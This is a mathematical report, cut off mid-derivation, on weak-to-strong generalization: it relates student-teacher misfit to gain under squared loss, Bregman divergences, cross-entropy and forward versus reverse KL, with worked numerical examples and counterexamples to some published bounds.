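# Misfit and gain in weak-to-strong generalization beyond squared loss: Bregman divergences, cross-entropy and the two directions of KL

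## Weak-to-strong training and the squared-loss result

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model (the student) to become more accurate than the less capable model (the teacher) that supplied its training labels. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do, a problem they cannot yet study directly. A student that could only copy its teacher would not improve on it, but in experiments students often do. One strand of theory ties the size of the improvement to how much the student and teacher still disagree after training.

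This work began with an OpenAI experiment published in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small pretrained language model, the teacher, on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, marked the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. Students beat their teachers in virtually every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Students typically recovered roughly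 10% of the gap on the preference task, and close to zero on chess with the smallest teachers. Larger students also agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they were trained only to match their teachers' labels.

Researchers still use the setup. In 2026 Anthropic ran it on two small open-weight Qwen models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and a group of Claude agents then recovered 97%. According to The Decoder, the agents' result did not carry over to production.

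### Teacher, student and target

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the experiment into a geometry problem. Their main simplification concerns what training can change. Each model arrives with a representation, a map from an input $x$ to a list of numbers, which pretraining has produced and which stays frozen. Learning a task means choosing a head, the final layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. (Burns and colleagues adjusted the whole network, so the theory describes a more restricted student than the one in their experiment.)

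Let $h_w$ and $h_s$ be the frozen representations of the teacher and student. The teacher is $w(x) = f_w(h_w(x))$ for some head $f_w$, and the student is $s(x) = f(h_s(x))$, with $f$ drawn from a class of heads $\mathcal{F}$. Let $V$ be the set of functions the student can reach by varying its head. Both models are judged against the target $g(x)$, which is the correct number in regression and the true label probability in classification.

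For regression, Charikar and colleagues measure the difference between two functions by their average squared distance over the inputs,

$$d(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(a(x)-b(x))^2\big].$$

The teacher's test loss is $d(g,w)$, the student's is $d(g,s)$, and the gain is $d(g,w) - d(g,s)$. The misfit, $d(s,w)$, is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. A theorem connecting the gain to the misfit is useful because anyone with the two models and some unlabeled inputs can compute the misfit, but computing the gain requires $g$, which a person supervising a superhuman system would not have.

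### The theorem and its proof

Charikar and colleagues make two assumptions about the student. The first is convexity: for any two heads in $\mathcal{F}$ and any weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the weighted average of the two heads' outputs is itself the output of a head in $\mathcal{F}$. Linear heads pass this test, since an average of linear functions is linear. The second is realizability, which means that some allowed head makes the student equal to the target exactly, so that $g$ lies in $V$. They assume nothing about the teacher. If training finds the member of $V$ closest to the teacher, in average squared distance over the whole input distribution, then

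$$d(g,s) \le d(g,w) - d(s,w).$$

In words, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof is short. Insert $s$ between $g$ and $w$ and expand the square:

$$d(g,w) = d(g,s) + d(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x)-s(x))(s(x)-w(x))\big].$$

Dropping the last term gives the theorem, provided that the term is not negative. To see that it isn't, take a small step from the student toward the target, $s_t = s + t(g-s)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Realizability puts $g$ in $V$, and convexity then puts the whole segment from $s$ to $g$ in $V$, so $s_t$ was available during training. Training chose $s$ because nothing in $V$ lies closer to $w$, hence $d(s_t,w) \ge d(s,w)$. Expanding the left side gives

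$$d(s_t,w) = d(s,w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x)-s(x))(s(x)-w(x))\big] + t^2 d(g,s).$$

Subtract $d(s,w)$, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. What survives is the cross term, and it must be at least zero.

The teacher, student and target form a triangle, and the student is the projection of the teacher onto $V$, meaning the nearest point of $V$. The sign of the cross term implies that the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from $s$ toward $g$ would bring the student closer to the teacher, so $s$ would not be the nearest point. Because of this angle, the squared distance from teacher to target is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to target.

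A toy example shows how the inequality works and how the student can still have error. Suppose two inputs are equally likely and the target is 2 on both. The teacher predicts 3 on one and 5 on the other, and the student can only predict a single constant. Trained on the teacher's labels, the student predicts 4. The teacher's test loss is $(1+9)/2 = 5$ and the student's is 4, so the gain is 1, equal to the misfit. If constants above 3 are excluded, the class is still convex and still contains the target, but the student now predicts 3. Its test loss falls to 1 and the misfit rises to 2, while the gain is 4, twice the misfit.

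The equality in the first version holds because the set of all constants extends in both directions through $s$, so the step $t$ can be negative as well as positive, and the cross term has to vanish. The equality also holds for any unrestricted linear head that can reach the target. The student in that version kept the teacher's average overshoot of 2, because a constant can express an overshoot. It removed only the part of the teacher's error that its own class could not reproduce. If the teacher already lies in $V$, the student copies it, and misfit and gain are both zero.

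### How far the experiments bear it out

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on synthetic regression tasks with linear heads and found gain and misfit roughly equal, as expected from the argument about unrestricted linear heads. Plots for molecular properties, essay scores and French service reviews followed the same trend, though the assumptions hold only roughly on these real datasets. In the solubility data (ESOL), the teacher's error minus the misfit, which should be an upper bound on the student's error, was negative for four of eight teachers. Squared error cannot be negative, so the exact inequality must have failed in those cases. In the most extreme one, the bound was −0.89 and the student's actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to error terms that appear when the student cannot quite reach the target and sees only a finite sample.

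In a second experiment, they swapped the models, so that the student had the poorer representation and the teacher the better one. Misfit still tracked the change in accuracy, but now the more the student disagreed with its teacher, the more accuracy it lost. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 samples to five tasks of 250, because the eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than the two-layer teacher. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which model is right. That conclusion depends on the realizability assumption, which nobody can verify without the correct labels.

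### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Most of the tasks in the original experiment were classification, where models output probabilities and training usually minimizes cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two classes, a single number $p$, the probability of the first class, describes a prediction. Three quantities are needed, all with natural logarithms. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

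$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Cross-entropy is the average penalty for predicting $q$ when the labels follow $p$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the part of that penalty that comes from $q$ differing from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Cross-entropy and KL divergence are related by $\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q) + H(p)$. KL is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise, so it behaves somewhat like a distance, but it is not symmetric. For example, if the teacher is undecided, $w = 0.5$, and the student is fairly sure, $s = 0.9$, then $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ is about 0.37. As the student approaches certainty, the first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

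So with KL one has to say each time which model stands in the first place. Four combinations matter, each averaged over the inputs:

| Name | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)$ | judges the student against the target |
| Reverse risk | $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)$ | judges the same pair with the order switched |
| Forward KL training | $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ | training objective, teacher first |
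| Reverse KL training | $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ | training objective, student first |

The teacher's test loss and reverse risk have the same definitions, with $w$ in place of $s$. Misfit also has two versions, depending on whether the student or the teacher comes first in the divergence.

Minimizing forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$, picks the same student as the usual practice of minimizing cross-entropy on the teacher's soft labels (its probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers). The two objectives differ only by the teacher's entropy $H(w)$, which is constant because the teacher's predictions stay fixed while the student learns. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) rely on this equivalence in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* when they analyze the standard setup through KL. The equivalence doesn't generally hold in the reverse direction.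 Reverse cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$, equals $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w) + H(s)$, and the student's entropy $H(s)$ changes as it trains, so the two reverse objectives generally pick different students.

Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so the order of the arguments is the only reliable way to tell which divergence is meant. This report follows Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, in calling teacher-first training "forward". Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, likewise call the student-first quantity "reverse misfit". But Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, use "forward" projection for minimizing over the first argument, which puts the student first, and then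 call the same objective reverse KL in their experiments.

### What the squared-loss proof leaves open

Charikar and colleagues stated that their theorem does not cover classification. They expected the qualitative link between misfit and gain to hold there too, but thought the training objective would probably need extra terms, such as the one Burns and colleagues added to reward a student's confidence in its own answers.

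KL divergence is asymmetric, which is one obstacle to extending the squared-loss result. Training with squared loss minimizes the squared distance between student and teacher, and the theorem subtracts that same distance from the teacher's loss. Squared distance is the same in both directions, so both steps can use it. With KL, the two steps may need different directions, and standard training already puts the teacher first. Squared error and KL are both Bregman divergences, a family that keeps enough of the geometry of squared distance to make a general version of the result worth looking for.

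The student class is the other obstacle. A typical two-class head computes a linear score and passes it through the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Averages of such heads fall outside the class. Suppose the representation is a single number $z$, and one head switches sharply from near 0 to near 1 at $z=-5$ while another does so at $z=5$. Their average rises to one half, stays there across the middle, and rises again. No single logistic curve has a plateau in the middle, so the straight segment between the two heads, which the proof uses, leaves the class at once. Xu and colleagues raise the same problem for softmax, the multiclass version of the logistic function.

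Some evidence suggests that the problem is milder in practice than in theory. Charikar and colleagues repeated a synthetic experiment with nonlinear functions, including the logistic function, applied after the linear head, and gain still tracked misfit closely. But they had no proof for that case, and they still used squared loss.

The class of logistic heads is convex in logits (log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$) but not in probabilities. Averaging the logits of two heads averages their linear scores, which gives another logistic head. Whether convexity in logits is enough for a projection argument depends on which direction of KL the training minimizes.

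## The inequality for Bregman divergences and cross-entropy

The squared-loss proof uses two facts. The squared distance from target to teacher is the sum of the squared distance from target to student, the squared distance from student to teacher, and a cross term. The cross term cannot be negative when the student is the closest available point to the teacher. Both facts have counterparts for all Bregman divergences, a family of difference measures that includes KL divergence and that Lev Bregman introduced in 1967 for problems in convex optimization.

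### Bregman divergences and their generators

Take a strictly convex, differentiable function $\psi$ and draw its tangent at a point $y$. Since $\psi$ curves upward, the tangent runs below it everywhere except at $y$. The Bregman divergence is the height of the gap at another point $x$:

$$D_\psi(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \langle \nabla\psi(y),\, x-y\rangle.$$

Here $\psi$ is the generator, $\nabla\psi(y)$ is its slope at $y$, and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is ordinary multiplication when $x$ and $y$ are single numbers. With $\psi(x)=x^2$, the tangent at $y=2$ is $4x-4$. At $x=5$ the curve is at 25 and the tangent is at 16, so the gap is 9, the squared distance between 5 and 2. The gap is zero only when $x=y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ usually changes the value, because the tangent touches the curve at $y$ and the gap is measured at $x$.

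Four generators cover the cases that Mulgund and Pabbaraju list:

| Loss | Generator | Slope of the generator | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $x^2$ | $2x$ | $(x-y)^2$ |
| KL divergence | $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ |
| Logistic cost | $\log(1+e^x)$ | $\sigma(x)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma(y)\Vert\sigma(x))$ |
| Itakura–Saito | $-\log x$ | $-1/x$ | $\frac{x}{y}-\log\frac{x}{y}-1$ |

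(Their table halves the squared error and omits the minus sign from the Itakura–Saito slope.) The generator of KL is the negative entropy, $-H(p)$. Its tangent at $q$ has the value $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)=-\mathrm{CE}(p,q)$ at $p$. The gap between the generator and this tangent at $p$ is therefore $\mathrm{CE}(p,q)-H(p)$, which is KL. With more than two classes, the generator becomes $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ and the same calculation works. The Itakura–Saito divergence compares positive numbers and depends only on their ratio.

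The KL and logistic rows contain the same quantity in different coordinates. In the logistic row, $x$ and $y$ are log-odds. Converting them to probabilities with the logistic function $\sigma$ and swapping their order gives the arguments in the KL row. Every Bregman divergence can be rewritten as another in the same way, by replacing each point with the slope of the generator there and swapping the arguments.

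A Bregman divergence is always strictly convex in its first argument, because as a function of $x$ it is $\psi$ minus an affine function. It need not be convex in its second argument, and the logistic cost is not. This is one reason the projections below vary the first argument.

For models $a$ and $b$, which are functions of an input, the average $\mathbb{E}_x[D_\psi(a(x),b(x))]$ over the inputs is itself a Bregman divergence, with the average of $\psi(a(x))$ as its generator. From here on, $D(a,b)$ means this average, and $\mathrm{KL}(a\Vert b)$ means the average KL divergence over the inputs when $a$ and $b$ are models.

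### The three-point identity

Write out $D(x,y)+D(y,z)$ from the definition. The terms $\psi(y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\psi(x)-\psi(z)-\langle\nabla\psi(y),x-y\rangle-\langle\nabla\psi(z),y-z\rangle.$$

Now write out $D(x,z)$, splitting $x-z$ into $(x-y)+(y-z)$:

$$\psi(x)-\psi(z)-\langle\nabla\psi(z),x-y\rangle-\langle\nabla\psi(z),y-z\rangle.$$

The two expressions differ in a single term, so

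$$D(x,z)=D(x,y)+D(y,z)+\langle x-y,\;\nabla\psi(y)-\nabla\psi(z)\rangle.$$

This is the three-point identity, or generalized law of cosines. The name comes from the school formula for the third side of a triangle, where a correction for the angle joins the two squared sides. Putting the target, student and teacher in for $x$, $y$ and $z$ gives

$$D(g,w)=D(g,s)+D(s,w)+\mathbb{E}_x\langle g-s,\;\nabla\psi(s)-\nabla\psi(w)\rangle.$$

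For squared loss the last term is $2\,\mathbb{E}_x[(g-s)(s-w)]$, the cross term from Charikar and colleagues' proof. For KL with two classes, the difference in probabilities, $g-s$, is instead multiplied by the difference in log-odds between $s$ and $w$. The identity is algebraic and holds for any three models, however they were trained. The gain is at least the misfit $D(s,w)$ exactly when the cross term is not negative.

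### Projection and the Pythagorean inequality

The sign follows from how the student is trained. We assume that the student class $V$ is convex and closed, where closed means that $V$ contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The Bregman projection of the teacher $w$ onto $V$ is the member $s$ that minimizes $D(s,w)$, with the student in the first argument. This projection exists, and strict convexity makes it unique.

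As before, take a small step from the student toward any member $g$ of the class, $s_t=s+t(g-s)$. Applying the identity to $s_t$, $s$ and $w$ gives

$$D(s_t,w)=D(s_t,s)+D(s,w)+t\,\mathbb{E}_x\langle g-s,\;\nabla\psi(s)-\nabla\psi(w)\rangle.$$

Since $V$ is convex, $D(s_t,w)\ge D(s,w)$ as with squared loss, so $D(s_t,s)$ plus $t$ times the cross term is at least zero. But $D(s_t,s)$ is the gap between a curve and its own tangent very near the point where they touch, and there the gap vanishes faster than $t$ does. (For squared loss it is $t^2 d(g,s)$.) Divide by $t$, let $t$ shrink, and only the cross term is left, so it cannot be negative. The result is the generalized Pythagorean inequality:

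$$D(g,w)\ge D(g,s)+D(s,w)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } V.$$

The proof requires the student to be the first argument of the divergence in the training objective and the misfit, and the second argument in the test loss $D(g,s)$.

### Theorem 4.1 and its conditions

Real training stops near a minimum, not on it, and a class of heads need not be closed. Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju extends the inequality to students that come close. The setting is the familiar one, with frozen representations and a trainable head, and the main version assumes finitely many possible inputs (their appendix treats the infinite case). The conditions are these:

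- The generator is strictly convex and differentiable, and the target, the teacher and every allowed student take values strictly inside the region where it is finite. For KL that means probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.
- Some allowed head makes the student equal to the target (realizability).
- The class of heads is convex. For KL with the student first, this is convexity in probabilities.
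- For any fixed $y$, if $D_\psi(x_n,y)$ tends to zero along a sequence of points $x_n$, then $x_n$ tends to $y$ (sequential consistency).

Then for every tolerance $\epsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ with the following property. Any student in the class whose training objective $D(s,w)$ lies within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable value satisfies

$$D(g,s)\le D(g,w)-D(s,w)+\epsilon.$$

The only condition on the teacher is that its outputs lie in the permitted range. In the KL case, this excludes a teacher that gives yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities, because if $w$ is exactly 1, $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ is infinite for every student that assigns nonzero probability to the other answer.

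To prove the theorem, Mulgund and Pabbaraju apply the Pythagorean inequality twice. Let $\bar s$ be the exact projection of the teacher onto the closure of the class, that is, the class together with its limits. The inequality holds for $\bar s$ without any error. Now put the trained student $s$ in the place of $g$, which is legitimate because $g$ could be any member of the class. This gives

$$D(s,\bar s)\le D(s,w)-D(\bar s,w)\le\delta,$$

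so a student with nearly the lowest training loss has a small divergence from the ideal student. Since there are only finitely many inputs, each with some positive probability, a small average divergence is also small at every single input. What remains is to show that $s$ and $\bar s$ make nearly the same predictions. If they do, continuity lets $s$ replace $\bar s$ in both the test loss and the misfit at a cost of at most $\epsilon$.

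### Sequential consistency and Pinsker's inequality

That last step needs sequential consistency, because a small divergence does not always mean a small distance. For example, the Itakura–Saito divergence between 1.1 and 1 is about 0.0047, and so is the divergence between 1,100 and 1,000, although the first pair is 0.1 apart and the second is 100 apart. No single threshold on the divergence can therefore guarantee closeness across the whole range. When $y$ is fixed, this problem disappears and the condition is mild. The divergence is positive everywhere on a small sphere around $y$, and convexity in the first argument prevents it from being smaller farther out. So as the divergence shrinks to zero, $x$ must end up inside the sphere, however small the sphere is.

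For KL, Pinsker's inequality does the same job with explicit numbers. With two classes it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)\ge 2(p-q)^2.$$

If the KL divergence between two predictions is at most 0.0002, their probabilities differ by at most 0.01, wherever they lie between 0 and 1. With many classes, the KL divergence bounds the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities in the same way. Sequential consistency therefore doesn't need to be a separate assumption when the loss is KL.

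The tolerance $\epsilon$ is less explicit. Pinsker's inequality bounds how far the student is from the ideal one, but how much that distance changes the KL depends on how close the probabilities come to 0 or 1, where KL is very steep. Mulgund and Pabbaraju give no formula connecting $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, which Xu and colleagues count among the result's weaknesses.

### Corollary 4.2: cross-entropy

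For classification the conditions reduce to realizability, convexity in probabilities, and outputs strictly between 0 and 1. If the student's training objective $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ comes within $\delta$ of its lowest value, then

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,s)\le\mathrm{CE}(g,w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)+\epsilon.$$

The $\epsilon$ disappears when the student is the exact minimizer, which exists when the class is closed. Cross-entropy is not a Bregman divergence, since $\mathrm{CE}(g,g)$ equals the target's entropy $H(g)$ rather than zero. The corollary can still use cross-entropy for the two test losses, because adding $H(g)$ to both sides of the KL inequality turns both of them from KL divergences into cross-entropies. The misfit cannot be converted this way, because $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$ exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ by the student's entropy, and nothing on the other side cancels that.

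So the corollary covers a student that has minimized $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, which is reverse KL training. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the teacher's soft labels minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ instead, and the corollary gives no guarantee for it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju call their recipe non-standard and possibly counterintuitive. They evaluate the student with the usual loss, which has the target in the first argument, but train it with the arguments reversed.

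### Yao and colleagues' independent proof

Yao and colleagues, in their paper comparing reverse and forward KL, arrived at the same inequality independently. Their Theorem 2 assumes a convex class that contains the target and a student that exactly minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, and concludes

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)\le\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w).$$

Mulgund and Pabbaraju cite the Pythagorean inequality as a known fact about Bregman divergences and focus on students that only approximate the minimum. Yao and colleagues derive what they need directly, using the small step $s_t$, for squared loss and KL separately. In the KL case they expand $\mathrm{KL}(s_t\Vert s)$ in powers of $t$. The first-order term is proportional to the sum over classes of $g-s$, which is zero because the probabilities of both models add up to one. Only terms of order $t^2$ and higher remain, so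 the cross term has to be nonnegative, as above. Since they assume an exact minimizer, they need neither sequential consistency nor an $\epsilon$. Their direct calculation is easier to check, while Theorem 4.1 covers any sequentially consistent Bregman divergence and tolerates imperfect training.

Theorem 2 requires the student's class to be convex in probabilities. Classes that qualify include constants and all weighted averages of a fixed list of classifiers. Fine-tuning a classifier's last linear layer does not give such a class, because the layer feeds a logistic or softmax function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju still present the theorem as a result about fine-tuning that layer, on the ground that linear functions form a convex set. They acknowledge the problem and handle logistic heads by letting the student average many of them, which adds an error term.

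### A worked example

The KL inequality can be checked by hand in a small example. Two inputs are equally likely, and the target probability is 0.7 on both. The teacher predicts 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other. The student must predict the same probability on both inputs, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. These constant predictions form a convex class that contains the target, so every condition of the inequality holds.

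Reverse KL training minimizes the average of $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert 0.9)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert 0.6)$ over the constant $s$. The derivative of that average with respect to $s$ is the log-odds of $s$ minus the mean of the teacher's log-odds, so the two are equal at the minimum. The teacher's log-odds are $\log 9\approx 2.197$ and $\log 1.5\approx 0.405$. Their mean is 1.301, which corresponds to a probability of $s\approx 0.786$. Forward KL training would give 0.75, the plain average of the teacher's probabilities. The reverse KL calculation is an instance of a general rule that Xu and colleagues use. To minimize an average Bregman divergence over the first argument, with no other restriction, one averages the slopes of the generator and converts back.

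The losses follow from the definition of KL:

| Quantity | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's test loss, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)$ | 0.1537 | 0.0216 | 0.0876 |
| Student's test loss, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)$ | 0.0203 | 0.0203 | 0.0203 |
| Misfit, $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ | 0.0563 | 0.0784 | 0.0674 |

Up to rounding, 0.0876 is the sum of 0.0203 and 0.0674. The gain equals the misfit because the cross term is the constant $g-s$ times the average difference between the student's log-odds and the teacher's, and that average is zero. The relation holds on average but not for every input. On the second input the student is barely better than the teacher, and its misfit there is more than three times the teacher's loss.

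Measuring test loss in cross-entropy instead of KL divergence adds the entropy of the target, 0.6109, to each loss. The teacher's loss becomes 0.6985 and the student's 0.6311, so the gain is still 0.0674. Using $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$ as the misfit would give about 0.59, far more than the gain.

As in the squared-loss example, capping the constants turns the equality into a strict inequality. If the class contains only constants up to 0.75, the student predicts 0.75. Its test loss drops to 0.0064 and the misfit rises to 0.0711, which is less than the gain of 0.0812. The cap helps because it excludes some of the values on the teacher's side of the target.

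### Copied teachers and falling accuracy

As with squared loss, a student whose class contains the teacher copies it, so misfit and gain are both zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that their result therefore does not guarantee a large improvement over every teacher. A richer student class makes the realizability condition more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that the student can imitate the teacher's errors.

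A lower loss also does not imply higher accuracy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect the two to improve together, since a sensible loss correlates with accuracy, but they claim no theorem. The constant student gives a counterexample. Suppose the first class has a target probability of 0.55 on both inputs, and the teacher predicts 0.6 on one and 0.1 on the other. The teacher then picks the likelier class only on the first input. The student averages the teacher's log-odds, which gives a probability of about 0.29 on both inputs. The test loss falls from 0.315 to 0.147, and the gain of 0.168 equals the misfit, as the theory requires. Yet the student picks the less likely class on both inputs. Most of the teacher's loss came from overconfidence in its wrong answer, and the student removed much of that overconfidence but also lost the right answer on the first input. The student's probabilities may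 well be better for someone who acts on them, but its accuracy is lower.

### Outside the Bregman family

Once training has finished, moving the student $s$ slightly toward the target $g$ does not reduce the divergence from the teacher. This covers only small steps, but the inequality concerns the target itself, which may be far from the student. The proof extends the result to the target because the cross term of a Bregman divergence is linear in $g-s$, so it has the same sign for a small step as for the full step.

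Only Bregman divergences have this linearity. Suppose $D$ is a smooth divergence and $D(x,z)-D(x,y)$ is always affine in $x$. Fix $z$ and let $\psi(x)=D(x,z)$. Then $D(x,y)$ is $\psi(x)$ minus an affine function that touches $\psi$ at $y$ and never rises above it, which is the definition of a Bregman divergence. For other divergences, the inequality may hold in special cases, but this proof no longer applies and counterexamples are easy to find.

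Suppose the loss is the absolute difference $|p-q|$, which for two classes is the total variation distance. The target is 0.7 on each of three equally likely inputs, and the teacher predicts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The student is the constant closest to the teacher, which is the median of its predictions, 0.6. The teacher's average loss is 0.133, the student's is 0.1, and the misfit is also 0.1, so the gain is only a third of the misfit.

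A smooth divergence can fail more gently. The squared Hellinger distance between two probabilities is

$$1-\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If misfit and gain are measured in squared Hellinger distance, the target is constant, and the student is the constant that minimizes the misfit, then the gain equals the misfit times one minus the squared Hellinger distance between student and target. The gain is therefore smaller than the misfit unless the student is perfect or the misfit is zero. For a teacher that predicts 0.9 and 0.6, the gain is 99.7% of the misfit if the target is 0.7, but 73% if the target is 0.1. The misfit can thus be very close to the gain when the student is near the target, but can overstate it considerably when the student is far from it.

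Total variation and squared Hellinger are both f-divergences, a family that measures how far the ratio of two probabilities strays from one:

$$D_f(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right),\qquad f \text{ convex},\; f(1)=0.$$

For training losses from this family, *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives an upper bound on the student's improvement that involves the square root of the misfit. The bound does not guarantee that the student will improve.

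KL divergence is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, with $f(t)=t\log t$. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, proved that it is the only divergence in both families, up to a constant factor. Their proof sets the two formulas equal for two classes and lets $q$ go to zero. In that limit, the slope of the Bregman generator at $xq$ minus its slope at $q$ must depend only on the ratio $x$, as it does when the slope is a logarithm.

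The result holds for any number of classes, including two. The number of classes does matter for a different result, about which divergences stay the same when classes are regrouped without losing information. Suppose one prediction is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and another is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The first two classes are equally likely within each prediction, so merging them loses no information for telling the predictions apart. The KL divergence stays the same, but the summed squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.32. Jiao and colleagues showed that with three or more classes, KL is the only Bregman divergence that stays the same under every such regrouping. With two classes there is almost nothing to regroup, so every Bregman divergence whose generator treats the two classes alike has this property, including squared error.

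Squared error for two classes is nevertheless not an f-divergence. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ does not change $D_f$, so we can assume that $f$ is nonnegative. If $(p-q)^2$ were an f-divergence, setting $p=xq$ would give $q f(x)\le(x-1)^2q^2$, and hence $f(x)\le(x-1)^2q$ for arbitrarily small $q$. Then $f$ would be zero everywhere and so would the divergence, which is a contradiction.

The order of the arguments matters even within this overlap. As a function of probabilities $p$ and $q$, in that order, the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ is still an f-divergence, with $f(t)=-\log t$, but it is not a Bregman divergence. It is a Bregman divergence only as a function of log-odds, as the logistic row of the table shows, and the projection argument then requires a class that is convex in log-odds.

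## Which direction of KL divergence gives which guarantee

Two choices decide what a projection argument can prove for KL. The first is the direction of training: reverse KL training varies the first argument of the divergence, and forward KL training varies the second. The other is the kind of straight path that stays inside the student's class. In a class convex in probabilities, one can move from the student to the target by averaging their probabilities. In a class convex in logits, one does it by averaging their log-odds. The combinations give four cases:

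| Student class | Training | What follows | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in probabilities | Reverse KL | $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)\le\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ | Mulgund and Pabbaraju; Yao and colleagues |
| Convex in probabilities | Forward KL | $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)\le\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)$ | Known lemma, own application |
| Convex in logits | Forward KL | $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)\le\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert g)-\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ | Own derivation |
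| Convex in logits | Reverse KL | No exact guarantee; test loss can rise | Own counterexample |

Every row assumes that the class contains the target, that training reaches the exact minimum over the whole input distribution, and that all predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1. "Own" marks results that none of the cited papers state. The numerical examples below are also this report's own calculations.

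### Reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy

The first row is Corollary 4.2 for an exact minimizer. It does not carry over to reverse cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$, although Yao and colleagues extend it that way. Under the same assumptions, their Corollary 2 claims

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,s)\le\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{CE}(g,w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)\big)+\log k,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. They call $\log k$ negligible for two classes. But $\log 2$ is the cross-entropy of a model that answers every question with 0.5, so even a correct bound of this form could never certify a student as better than guessing.

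The bound is also false. Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability, so on a single input, minimizing it moves the student's prediction to one end of the allowed range. Take a target of 0.6, a teacher that predicts exactly 0.6, and a student that can predict any constant from 0.01 to 0.99. The student that minimizes reverse cross-entropy predicts 0.99. Its test cross-entropy is 1.85, which exceeds both the upper bound of 0.80 and the teacher's 0.67. The proof reverses a sign in a difference of entropies. With the sign corrected, the argument yields only $\mathrm{CE}(g,w)\ge\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$, which does not involve the student's test loss.

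Reverse KL avoids this because it subtracts the student's entropy from the reverse cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for being more certain than the teacher. In the same example, it is minimized at the teacher's 0.6.

### Forward KL on a class convex in probabilities

Ordinary training on soft labels minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$. Take the small step $s_t=s+t(g-s)$ once more and differentiate the training objective at $t=0$. With a sum over the classes $i$, the derivative is

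$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i-s_i}{s_i}=1-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i g_i\,\frac{w_i}{s_i}.$$

The student is a minimizer, so the derivative cannot be negative, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i g_i\,\frac{w_i}{s_i}\le 1.$$

To turn this into a statement about test loss, use an identity that Yao and colleagues give as their Proposition 1. For any three models,

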